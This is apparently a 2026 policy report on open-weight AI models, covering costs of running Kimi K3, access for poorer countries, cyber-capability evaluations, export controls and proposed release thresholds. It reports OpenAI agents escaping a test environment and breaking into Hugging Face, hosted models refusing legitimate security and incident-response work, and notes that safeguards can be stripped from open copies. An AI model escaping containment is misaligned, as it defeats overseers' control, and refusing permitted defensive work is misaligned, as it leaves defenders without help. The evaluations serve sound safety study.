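The reply works better for preparing for a dangerous release than for preventing one. Testing a model after release can't recall its weights, and a European fine does little to deter a developer with no business in Europe. Prevention would require the cooperation of the developer's own government, which is China's for most of the strongest open-weight models.

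## Do open weights give poorer countries lasting access to AI?

Open weights give a poorer country lasting access to a model, but not to the chips, electricity and skilled staff needed to run it. Small models need so little of these that many universities and ministries could run them. For a model the size of Kimi K3, most would do better to pay for hosted access and keep a copy of the weights in case that access ends.

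The case for open weights as a form of capacity sharing has four premises, and all of them have to hold:

- the weights are free;
- a country can run them;
- it can adapt them to its own needs;
- nobody can take them away.

### The price of the weights

Anyone can download Kimi K3 for free. The 1.56-terabyte model would take about a day and a half to download on a steady 100-megabit connection, and it fits on one ordinary hard disk.

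Most users in poorer countries will never owe Moonshot AI anything either. A ministry that offered farmers a chatbot built on K3 couldn't rely on the licence's exemption for internal use, because the public would see the model's answers. But Moonshot AI doesn't count offering a finished product with the model built into particular features as selling model access, so the ministry would probably owe nothing.

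Local cloud companies are in a worse position. The licence's $20 million threshold counts all revenue of a company and its affiliates, not just revenue from AI. Safaricom, Kenya's largest telecoms company, takes in about $3 billion a year, so it would need an agreement with Moonshot before selling access to K3, even if the service lost money. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. According to Exploring ChatGPT, Reuters reported that Moonshot wanted up to 30 per cent of revenue from some hosts. Hosts will presumably pass some of this cost on to their customers. Most people in poorer countries can't run the weights themselves, so they may pay indirectly for a model that is free to those who can.

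### Running Kimi K3

Moonshot published K3's weights at four bits per parameter. The company trained the model to work at this precision, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, so users can't halve the file in the usual way, by converting it from eight bits to four. The download is larger than the 1.4 terabytes that four bits per parameter would take, because it also includes a scaling factor for every block of 32 parameters and some parts of the model that Moonshot left at higher precision.

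Each Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, which is too little to hold the model. The recipe in *Kimi K3* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a free program for running models, uses two such servers. Newer chips have more memory. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) says that K3 can "barely fit" in one server with eight B300s and needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200s. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from a cloud company, describes a working setup with 32 H100s, which are older still.

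Renting Hyperstack's 32 chips cost $64 an hour, or about $560,000 for a year of continuous use. This was a "spot" price for spare capacity, which Hyperstack can take back when another customer needs it.

How this compares with hosted access depends on how much work the chips can do. Lambda, another cloud company, ran K3 on 16 B200s and sent it 32 requests at a time. Each request contained 8,192 tokens (roughly 6,000 words) and asked for an answer of about 1,500 words. The chips completed about 520 answers an hour, and each answer took nearly four minutes.

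SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists Moonshot's hosted price as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At that price, one of these long answers would cost 5.5 cents, and an hour's worth would cost about $29. Lambda's B200s would have to rent for about $1.80 each per hour to match that. Hyperstack was charging $2 per hour for an H100, a much older chip.

Suppose a ministry has 4,000 long documents to process every working day, or a million a year. That is about as many as Lambda's chips could handle in eight hours.

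| How the ministry uses K3 | Approximate yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Hosted access from Moonshot | $55,000 |
| 32 rented H100s, eight hours each working day | $128,000, if they are fast enough |
| 32 rented H100s, day and night | $560,000 |

The two lower rows leave out the cost of the engineers who would keep the system running. A hosting company spends less per answer because it serves many more customers with the same weights. Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more chips for this reason, and a single ministry would struggle to keep that many busy. The ministry might still pay more to run its own system if it handled medical records that couldn't leave the country, but hosted access would be the better choice for saving money.

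### Smaller models

A smaller model is cheaper to run. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, has one trillion parameters and fits on a single server with eight H200s. Spheron, a company that rents out such servers, put the cost at about $2.17 per million tokens in May. That is less than Moonshot charges for K3's input alone, though the real cost would be higher if the server stood idle at night. *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, published by the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer, gives instructions for running the previous version on one such server. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars, which a national research centre in a middle-income country could probably afford.

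Much smaller models will run almost anywhere. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 3.5 gigabytes at four bits per parameter and fits on an ordinary laptop. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that those with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up roughly 75 per cent of downloads. These small models are far weaker than K3, but sorting patients' messages at a clinic doesn't require the ability to run a long software project.

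A country can thus run open models that suit its means. Diplomats usually have in mind the open models that come close to the best closed ones, and those are harder for it to run.

### Who has the chips

According to the UN Scientific Panel, the United States and China together have 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. In 2025, researchers at the University of Oxford found large AI data centres in only 32 countries, and almost none in Africa or South America.

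One server is enough for a university laboratory, so a country can use open models despite this imbalance. The imbalance matters much more for public services. Giving 200,000 Zambians one long answer from K3 every day would take about 16 clusters like Lambda's, or 256 B200s. Answering short questions with a smaller model would take far fewer chips, but Zambia would still have to obtain them.

Open models haven't yet closed the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* estimates that 24.7 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, against 14.1 per cent in the Global South. The gap had grown from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in six months. Zambia was at 12.3 per cent and Cambodia at 5.1. Microsoft bases these figures on activity on its own products and adjusts them for factors such as internet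 access, so the estimates for poor countries are rough. DeepSeek had published the weights of a strong model in January 2025, but a year of free downloads was not enough to make up for missing connections, devices and skills. The gap might still have grown faster without open models.

### Local languages in Uganda and South-East Asia

The premise about adaptation is the best supported. InternetUA's *Відкриті китайські ШІ-моделі завантажили понад 10 мільярдів разів у світі* (2026), citing the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, reports that a non-profit in Uganda has used Alibaba's Qwen to build a model that covers 68 African languages. This seems to be a successor to Sunflower, a pair of models with 14 and 32 billion parameters that the Kampala group Sunbird AI published in 2025. Sunbird reported that they understood most of Uganda's languages better than any earlier model.

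Large developers usually start with the most widely spoken languages, such as Swahili, and may never reach the smaller ones. Sunbird could start with the smaller languages because it didn't need Alibaba to see a market in them. At four bits per parameter, the larger Sunflower model takes up about 16 gigabytes, so one good graphics card can run it.

Singapore's national AI programme took a similar approach for a whole region with Qwen-SEA-LION-v4. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) reports that the model has been popular with local users and benefited from Qwen's coverage of 119 languages. On the programme's own test of South-East Asian languages, it ranked first at its launch among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters. Singapore is rich, but it publishes the weights, so a developer in Cambodia or Indonesia can use them without paying to repeat the work. The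 programme had built earlier versions on models from Google and Meta, which shows that a project can change its foreign supplier and keep its local data and expertise.

These are good results on language tests, but neither project seems to have published evidence that more farmers got useful advice or that more patients understood their doctors.

### After the June cut-off

Foreign customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 for eighteen days in June 2026, but most could still use a weaker Anthropic model. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that Chinese state media described American technology controls as an attempt to put up an "AI Iron Curtain". A commentary in July promised a different order based on open source.

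The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), published in September, makes a broader argument. Its author, Hrant Kostanyan, compares using closed models to renting and using open ones to owning. He warns that a regulatory action or policy change at a few closed laboratories would affect every business that builds on their models, and he advises countries to develop open models of their own. Kostanyan has an interest in this conclusion because he works for Reflection, an American company that develops open models, but the June cut-off was a clear example of the risk he describes.

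A customer that lost hosted access to an open model could have moved to another host or downloaded the weights, and one already running its own copy on its own chips would have kept its access.

Moonshot's licence for K3 has no expiry date and no clause that lets the company cancel it, though it isn't explicitly irrevocable. A government that wanted to block new downloads would have to stop them on several websites. Hugging Face is American, but Alibaba runs a large alternative, ModelScope, which it says has 33 million developers from 239 countries and regions.

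As a precaution, a government that buys hosted access for daily work could also keep the weights on a disk and rent chips for one day a year to check that its staff can get the model running. At Hyperstack's price, the day would cost about $1,500. The plan would fail if nobody would rent chips to the government in a crisis, so the government would want a smaller model on its own hardware for its most important services.

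### Future releases and replacement chips

A country that owns a copy of an open-weight model can still fall behind, because it depends on foreign companies to keep publishing newer ones. Under China's draft controls, it would also depend on Beijing to let Chinese companies publish theirs. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) warns that limits on foreign downloads would reduce the appeal of Chinese models.

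The chips are also foreign. NVIDIA lists only its own Blackwell chips as supported hardware for K3, and the alternative that vLLM recommends comes from AMD, another American company. A government in Indonesia or Brazil now needs a US licence to import either. Its existing chips will keep working for some years, but it will eventually have to replace them.

Chinese chips may offer a way around this. People's Daily reports that the delivery company Meituan released a trillion-parameter model in June 2026 that it had trained and run on Chinese hardware, and followed it in November with a version meant to run faster and more cheaply. A country with two possible chip suppliers is safer than one with a single supplier, though it would still have none at home.

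### Who uses open models

Chinese open models are ahead of American ones by most measures, but the available figures provide little evidence of how many people in poorer countries run a model on their own machines.

Lambert and Brand count downloads from Hugging Face. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) counts the tokens that models processed on OpenRouter, a website where developers buy access to many models. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) reports which models South Korean developers built on. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) estimates visits to chatbot websites in 135 countries.

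| Measure | Period | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of open language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | One week in October 2026 | 86.7 trillion | 19.0 trillion |
| Base of new South Korean models | January to August 2026 | 49.3% | 35.9% |
| Visits to chatbot websites | August 2025 | About 7% | About 93% |

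The last row shows the opposite pattern because it mostly measures ordinary people's use of hosted chatbots, and American companies run the most popular ones. It doesn't count downloaded models at all, as Conversable Economist (2026) notes. It is also the oldest of the four figures, and the market changes every few months.

Download counts are a poor guide to use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so a program that fetches the same small model for each automatic test can add thousands of downloads, while a ministry that downloads K3 once and uses it to serve 10,000 staff adds one. Totals also vary widely with the counting method. Lambert and Brand counted 942 million downloads of Qwen up to March 2026, while *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) cites a Hugging Face figure of over 3 billion in six months. Chinese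 officials claim more than 10 billion for all Chinese open models. Lambert and Brand follow a fixed list of language models and filtered odd spikes out of their older data, which probably explains part of the difference.

More importantly, the download figures above are grouped by the developer's country, not the user's, so a Kenyan student's download of Qwen counts towards China's total. The grouping is also incomplete, since Hugging Face (2026) says about half of all downloads on its site are of models from individuals or groups with no clear home country.

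OpenRouter's figures measure work that models performed, but only on one website. They leave out anyone who buys directly from a developer or runs a private copy. Chu's total for the week was 172 trillion tokens, so about 66 trillion were in neither column.

Evidence from poorer countries is mostly about DeepSeek. Microsoft's estimates, reported by ClickOrlando (2026), put DeepSeek's market share at 11 to 14 per cent in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger, 49 per cent in Cuba and 56 per cent in Belarus. Wang and Siler-Evans found that Chinese models passed 10 per cent in 30 countries, with the largest gains in developing countries and those close to China. But DeepSeek's chatbot is free and is the default on many phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers. Its users rely on hosted access, which DeepSeek could withdraw. These figures show that a free Chinese service is popular where American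 ones are expensive or unavailable, but they aren't evidence that Africans are running open weights themselves.

Scientific papers are a better test of which models people choose deliberately. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles for language models that researchers had used rather than just mentioned. Among papers from 2026 that relied on a single family of models, 44 per cent used an open-weight one, and half of those used Qwen. Researchers in China account for much of this use. After adjusting for differences between the papers, Dunivin estimates that 37.1 per cent of those from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2 per cent of those with no visible link to China. Among papers with no visible link to China, 18.5 per cent used other open models. Open weights are therefore a normal research tool outside China too, though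 the comparison doesn't separate rich countries from poor ones.

### What the capacity schemes have delivered

Companies have published open-weight models without any treaty or aid programme. Official schemes were supposed to provide whatever else poorer countries need for lasting access to AI, but so far they have delivered little that anyone can verify.

| Scheme | Promise | Delivery by late 2026 |
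|---|---|---|
| China's five-year package | 5,000 training places | No public count of trainees found |
| China's five-year package | Weather-warning system for 30 countries | Running in 8 countries, with online trials in more than 50 |
| Pax Silica Fund | $250 million | No confirmed spending |
| Pax Pass | Awards of up to $50 million each | No confirmed award |
| UN Global Fund for AI | $3 billion | No publicly known pledges |
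| UN network of centres | Training and shared expertise | More than 20 countries have nominated centres |

China has made the most visible progress. Its weather system, MAZU, was operating in Pakistan, Ethiopia, Sri Lanka and five other countries by the autumn, according to InternetUA. Some of these countries may have had it before Xi's pledge in July, and its presence in a country is not evidence that people there received better warnings. The training places will take longer because China plans to offer them through regional cooperation centres, according to Chatham House.

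The comparison is a little unfair to the newer schemes, because China's package was only a few months old and the American fund dates from March. The UN has had longer, but it can spend only what governments have given it.

None of the six promises in the table would put AI chips in a poor country's university, even though a lack of chips is the main obstacle to running a good open model there. One eight-chip server for every member of the Group of 77, at around $400,000 each, would cost a little over $50 million, which is about a fifth of the planned Pax Silica Fund and less than 2 per cent of the UN's target. Each country could then run a model like Kimi K2.6 within its borders, if it could pay for the electricity and a few engineers and the US government approved the export licences.

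## Can the risks of open weights be controlled?

Governments can delay the release of a dangerous open-weight model and use the time to prepare, but they have very little control over it once its weights are public. A delay by one country alone achieves little, because developers elsewhere can publish a comparable model.

### The disagreement

Most people on both sides accept that published weights cannot be recalled and that open models are useful. They disagree about whether powerful open models help attackers or defenders more. The companies behind the open letter of July 2026 expect wide access to favour defenders, who can study the models, run them privately and keep working if one supplier fails. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks it at least as likely that attackers will gain more. When he set out Anthropic's position that month, he opposed a ban and called open-weight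 models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but he wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Anthropic could profit from rules that held back open competitors.

Both sides could be right about different dangers. A software company can often repair a flaw and send the fix to its customers within days, so a model that finds flaws may help the company as much as it helps an attacker. Amodei worries more about biology, where he thinks capable models might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defences take years even in the best case. The public evidence about hacking is much better than the public evidence about biology.

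### What the tests found

The closest thing to a shared scientific view is the International AI Safety Report, the work of more than 100 experts. 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to a summary by the research institute IISD. An earlier update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind closed ones. It also noted that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past models' safeguards about half the time, so keeping the weights private doesn't prevent misuse.

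The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested a series of Chinese open-weight models. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to its parent agency, NIST. That November, CAISI rated Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier on tests of hacking, coding, science, reasoning and mathematics, as reported in Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026).

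The most detailed of these evaluations is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026). CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own servers. It compared the results with those of closed American models, whose developers had switched off some safeguards so that CAISI could measure the models' full ability. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
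|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced school mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 98.6 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Computer security puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Building attacks on known browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 nearly matched the closed models on examination questions but was far behind on long practical tasks, including hacking. Overall, CAISI considered it similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. A government that judged the model's danger by its examination scores would greatly overestimate it.

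### Kimi K3 against a simulated company

CAISI and Britain's AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 while it was available only as a hosted service. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights, and updated it in August.

One test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable version of this software and must build the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. But K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is running any code the attacker chooses on the victim's machine. The strongest closed models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

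The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 computers. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which the institutes estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times.

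The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if somebody tells it to and gives it initial access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so K3 would do worse against a bank. But an attacker who has the weights can keep trying and train the model further.

K3's built-in safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly criminal purpose, but it never refused the ten attack-building tasks CAISI used to test its safeguards. Refusal results matter less for open models than for closed ones, since people can remove the safeguards from a copy they control.

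Cheaper models make repeated attempts easier. AISI found that a long run in the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far as the other two, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude run.

The security company Irregular found signs that open models are catching up with closed ones on long attacks. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every model with published results scored zero on the company's hardest set of hacking tasks at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some of these tasks in early 2026, and the open model K3 did so a few months later.

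AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. When Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, it brought one of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months, which would put a downloadable equivalent between August and November, though it warned that open models might not repeat such a large jump on schedule. Defenders may have little of this time left.

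### Who has actually misused AI

There is much less evidence that open-weight models have been used in real attacks than that they could carry them out. Two of the best-documented intrusions by AI agents involved closed models: the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude, which the UN panel cited, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI later disclosed that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were its own, so keeping the weights private hadn't prevented the attack. OpenAI had been measuring the agents' hacking skills with some of their safeguards relaxed when they escaped from the test environment and reached the internet. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that OpenAI took around ten days to notice.

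Misuse of open models is less likely to be discovered than misuse of closed ones. Anthropic found the spies because their requests passed through its servers, but nobody monitors what a criminal does with a private copy of GLM-5.2. We therefore can't infer much about how often open models are misused from the small number of known cases, and these cases don't prove that open models are safer.

### What open models do for defenders

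The Hugging Face break-in is also the best recent example of an open model's value in defence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. It first tried leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days. This also kept the passwords and other credentials in the logs on its own systems.

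GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job, although it was months behind the best closed models. Mishcon de Reya reports a similar problem in security testing, where hosted models regularly refuse legitimate tasks even when the tester has written permission. A defender who had prepared an open model in advance would not lose time to such refusals.

However, developers can provide the same benefit without publishing weights by giving vetted defenders less restricted versions of their hosted models. Mishcon de Reya favours this kind of tiered access. Hugging Face added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A small hospital would probably struggle to pass the vetting or to run GLM-5.2, so neither option would reach everyone who needs it.

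Open weights have a clearer advantage for outside scrutiny. CAISI and AISI could run only a selection of tests on K3 before its weights were released, because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Once a model's weights are published, researchers without government backing can repeat the work, whereas the developer of a closed model chooses which outsiders can examine its internals.

### Controls after publication

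Joe Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a place where a government can block something that a developer needs and can't easily get elsewhere.

A ban on using Chinese models in the United States would come too late to be effective. Amodei points out that criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban would mostly protect American AI companies from competition. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) adds that people elsewhere could still download the models, and that a ban could damage safety talks with Beijing.

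An article from Tech Policy Press compares this objection to the claim that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. It argues that a safety review has no force without a ban, even if some people will break the ban. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a file, unlike a gun, can be copied for free and doesn't have to be physically carried across a border.

Regulating hosts works better for models as large as K3, which most people use through a hosting company. Governments could require hosts to watch for misuse and close suspicious accounts, as the owners of closed models do. A skilled group could still rent the chips and run its own copy for tens of dollars an hour. The rule would stop some amateurs, at least until smaller models become good enough to do the same damage.

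### Chokepoints before publication

More controls are possible while a developer is still building a model. American officials and writers have proposed or tried controls at five points.

| Where the control applies | What a government would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and chip-making machines | Block sales to Chinese developers | Smuggling, and improving Chinese chips |
| Rented chips | Limit what foreign data centres may offer them | Hard to know who the real customer is |
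| Distillation | Stop bulk copying of closed models' answers | Can look like ordinary heavy use |
| Training data | Stop American firms from selling them data | Developers can buy or make data elsewhere |
| Release | Require tests before publication | Depends on the developer's own government |

Chips have the advantage of being physical. Mishcon de Reya calls them finite, scarce and traceable. It regards access to computing power as the only thing governments can realistically control. Amodei supports controls on chips, action against distillation, and testing models before release.

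A newer proposal is to restrict training data. American firms write and label specialised training material, and some of it ends up in Chinese models. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) argues that the United States could use existing law to stop sales to Chinese developers. This might slow those developers, but they could replace a data supplier far more easily than a chip factory.

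All the controls except the one on release affect closed models as much as open ones. They hold back Chinese developers whether or not a particular model is dangerous, and they do not stop an American company from publishing a dangerous one.

### Have chip controls slowed Chinese developers?

Export controls almost certainly explain some of China's lag in AI, but nobody seems to have published a credible estimate of how many months. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power. But it notes that DeepSeek still produced highly competitive models, because developers can make up for some of the shortage with more efficient methods.

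The United States has five times as much computing power as China in the largest known clusters, according to the UN panel. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year. A crude calculation from these figures, assuming that only compute matters, puts Chinese models about a year behind. The measured lag is three to eight months, depending on the model and the test. National totals are a poor guide to what any one laboratory can use, so the comparison is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the view that Chinese developers get more from each chip or get help from elsewhere.

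Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, may help developers because it takes much less compute than discovering the same abilities from scratch. Amodei says that it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones but can't put them ahead. Chinese laboratories allegedly copy his company's models, among others, so he has inside knowledge of the practice and also a grievance about it.

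Distillation may also affect which abilities spread. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak hacking results. This is plausible because a closed model that refuses to write attack code gives developers who train on its outputs few examples to use. If this explanation is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones.

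The other possible source is chips outside China. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had built K3 with export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand and had distilled American models through a platform designed to avoid detection. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to *White House* (Stan, 2026), and the matter was still unresolved at the end of the month. If Moonshot only rented the servers, it may have broken no rule, because BIS's general limits on rented chips date from November.

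If Moonshot trained K3 on Chinese chips, export controls have lost much of their effect. If it used American chips in Thailand, as alleged, K3 is better evidence of gaps in enforcement than of what Chinese developers could do without American hardware. BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Thailand, so Moonshot's next models should be a better test of the controls.

The American response to distillation is also recent. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the administration had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October. Anthropic acted on its own that month by stopping users from editing conversation records, a practice that had made the model's reasoning easier to extract, and by separating its older models more strictly from its newer ones.

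Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind as these pressures combine. There was little sign of this by early December, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind. A new data centre rule takes time to affect the models people can download, so the lag in the middle of 2027 will be more informative.

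Even supporters of controls mostly claim only that controls buy time. Just Security argues that controls can delay a rival but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open releases spread advances so widely. A delay of a few months is still valuable if software companies use it to fix the flaws that the newest closed models can find, but it helps much less against a biological threat that takes years to prepare for.

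### Why one country's ban achieves so little

The effect of a national ban on open releases depends on how capable the best open models from other countries are. In early December 2026, America's best open model, Ergo, trailed China's Kimi K3.1 Pro by 84 days.

If the United States alone had banned open releases, people would have lost Ergo but could still have downloaded the better Chinese model, so the ban would not have delayed the spread of dangerous abilities. If China alone had banned them, the best open model would have been Ergo (assuming no third country had a better one), and dangerous abilities would have spread about twelve weeks later. This twelve-week gap is in general ability, and the gap in hacking or biology could be different. But it shows why American restrictions on American open models would do so little for security at the moment, and why China's decisions matter so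 much.

A ban by both countries would provide more time, since developers in France and elsewhere are further behind. Each government would still worry that the other might cheat or change its mind, and that its own companies would lose customers in the meantime.

### What a joint threshold would need

Instead of a ban, governments could agree on a threshold of dangerous ability above which developers would not publish weights. Most models would fall below it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) similarly argues for rules that go beyond a choice between open and closed. A threshold would need an agreed test, somebody to run it and a way to detect breaches.

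Choosing the test is hard because the same model can pass one and fail another. In July 2026, K3 would have passed a rule that a model mustn't be able to take over a machine in ExploitBench, since it succeeded in none of 41 tasks. It would have failed a rule against completing "The Last Ones", which it did in one run out of ten. Negotiators would have to decide which of these results corresponds to real danger, and how much risk a release adds when similar models are already available.

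Simpler measures wouldn't solve the problem. China's draft controls and the EU's AI Act both use training compute, which is easy to define in advance but is a weak indicator of a model's hacking ability. GLM-5.2's scores show how uneven a model's abilities can be.

The test would also need some secret questions, because developers can train a model on a public test or train it to avoid showing a skill. Testers would have to check how much of a missing ability further training restores. Governments might share hacking tests of this kind, but they'd be far more cautious about detailed tests on biological weapons. CAISI's published biology results measure how often a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct.

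The tester needs access to a model before its release and the trust of both sides. CAISI and AISI came close to setting an example with K3 by publishing results before the weights came out. But they had no power to delay the release, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept CAISI as a neutral judge. When CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it to announce that "American AI dominates".

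A more realistic arrangement would have each government test its own developers' models with the same method. China could do this when companies register a release. The United States would have to make its voluntary scheme compulsory for models near the threshold, or at least persuade its open-model developers to take part. The fees for running the tests would be small, because ten GLM-5.2 runs of "The Last Ones" cost less than $500 at AISI's prices.

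This arrangement is more realistic than it may seem, because open weights are unusually easy to check. Once a developer publishes a model, the other government can download it and repeat the test. It would find out within weeks if the first government had approved a dangerous model. Inspectors of nuclear or chemical weapons rarely get such good evidence.

But people would already have copied the weights by the time a violation was discovered. Enforcement would therefore depend mainly on the threat of a penalty, which would do little to deter an employee from leaking the weights or a thief from stealing them. A threshold for open releases also wouldn't cover models that a government trains in secret for its own army, which Amodei considers the greater danger.

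### Who could supply the parts

No existing body could run such a system alone, but several could contribute to it.

| What the threshold needs | Who could supply it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed test | Safety institutes' network | China isn't a member |
| Test before release | AISI and CAISI; the EU's AI Office; China's commerce ministry through registration | Access to the other side's unreleased models, or trust in its results |
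| Notice of a breach | Any institute able to run the published model; the Paris Call's planned repository of results | A duty to report, and a fast way to warn others |
| Political agreement | The US–China dialogue; the G20 in 2027; the UN Dialogue in May 2027 | A public proposal for a shared threshold |
| Penalty | EU fines; Chinese export licences; American chip licences | Agreement on when to use them |

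The two rival blocs, WAICO and Pax Silica, have no testers of their own, so they would be more useful for spreading a threshold than for setting one. WAICO's agreement already calls for members to align their rules and standards, so China could propose an agreed test to the other 37 members. The United States could ask Pax Silica's members to adopt the same test and remind them that it reviews their chip orders.

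The UN panel could report on whether a proposed test measures real danger. Its mandate stops it from recommending a limit, but governments that distrust both CAISI and the Chinese government might accept the panel's description of the evidence.

The US–China dialogue is the obvious place to begin, since a deal that excluded either country would leave a large gap. Both governments had reasons to want limits by July 2026, when *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that each had signalled plans to rein in open-weight models. However, the American plans were mainly meant to protect investment in American models, and a threshold based on danger wouldn't serve that purpose. Webster argues that Chinese officials have more reason to fear cyberattacks on their own country.

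Amodei thinks China might join a global testing scheme because it also has an interest in preventing biological weapons. But he also wants to keep advanced chips out of China, and Chinese negotiators may ask why they should cooperate on safety with a country that is trying to hold them back. A narrow agreement on biology would avoid some of this conflict, since neither government gains a commercial advantage from letting people make viruses more dangerous. It would leave most open-weight models free to download, including nearly all those that poorer countries use.

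## Do countries have to choose between the blocs?

Countries don't have to choose between WAICO and Pax Silica, and Kazakhstan has joined both. Choosing hardware is harder, because the United States can attach conditions to the chips that most countries, including WAICO's members, use to run AI.

### The lists side by side

Kazakhstan is the only country named as both a Pax Silica member and a WAICO founder. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed it as a Pax Silica member on 25 June 2026, and three weeks later Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Other countries could also be in both, because press reports name only 22 of Pax Silica's 24 member countries and SESEC's list gives only 37 of WAICO's 38 founders.

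The table also covers the OECD's AI partnership and the nine governments known to have backed the Paris Call by 10 November.

| Lists compared | States on both |
|---|---|
| WAICO and Pax Silica | Kazakhstan |
| WAICO and the OECD's AI partnership | Brazil, Senegal, Serbia |
| WAICO and the Paris Call | None |
| Pax Silica and the OECD's AI partnership | 17 of the 22 named countries, including the United States, Japan, Germany, India, Singapore and Argentina |
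| Pax Silica and the Paris Call | Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, the United Kingdom |
| The OECD's AI partnership and the Paris Call | The same five, plus Canada and France |

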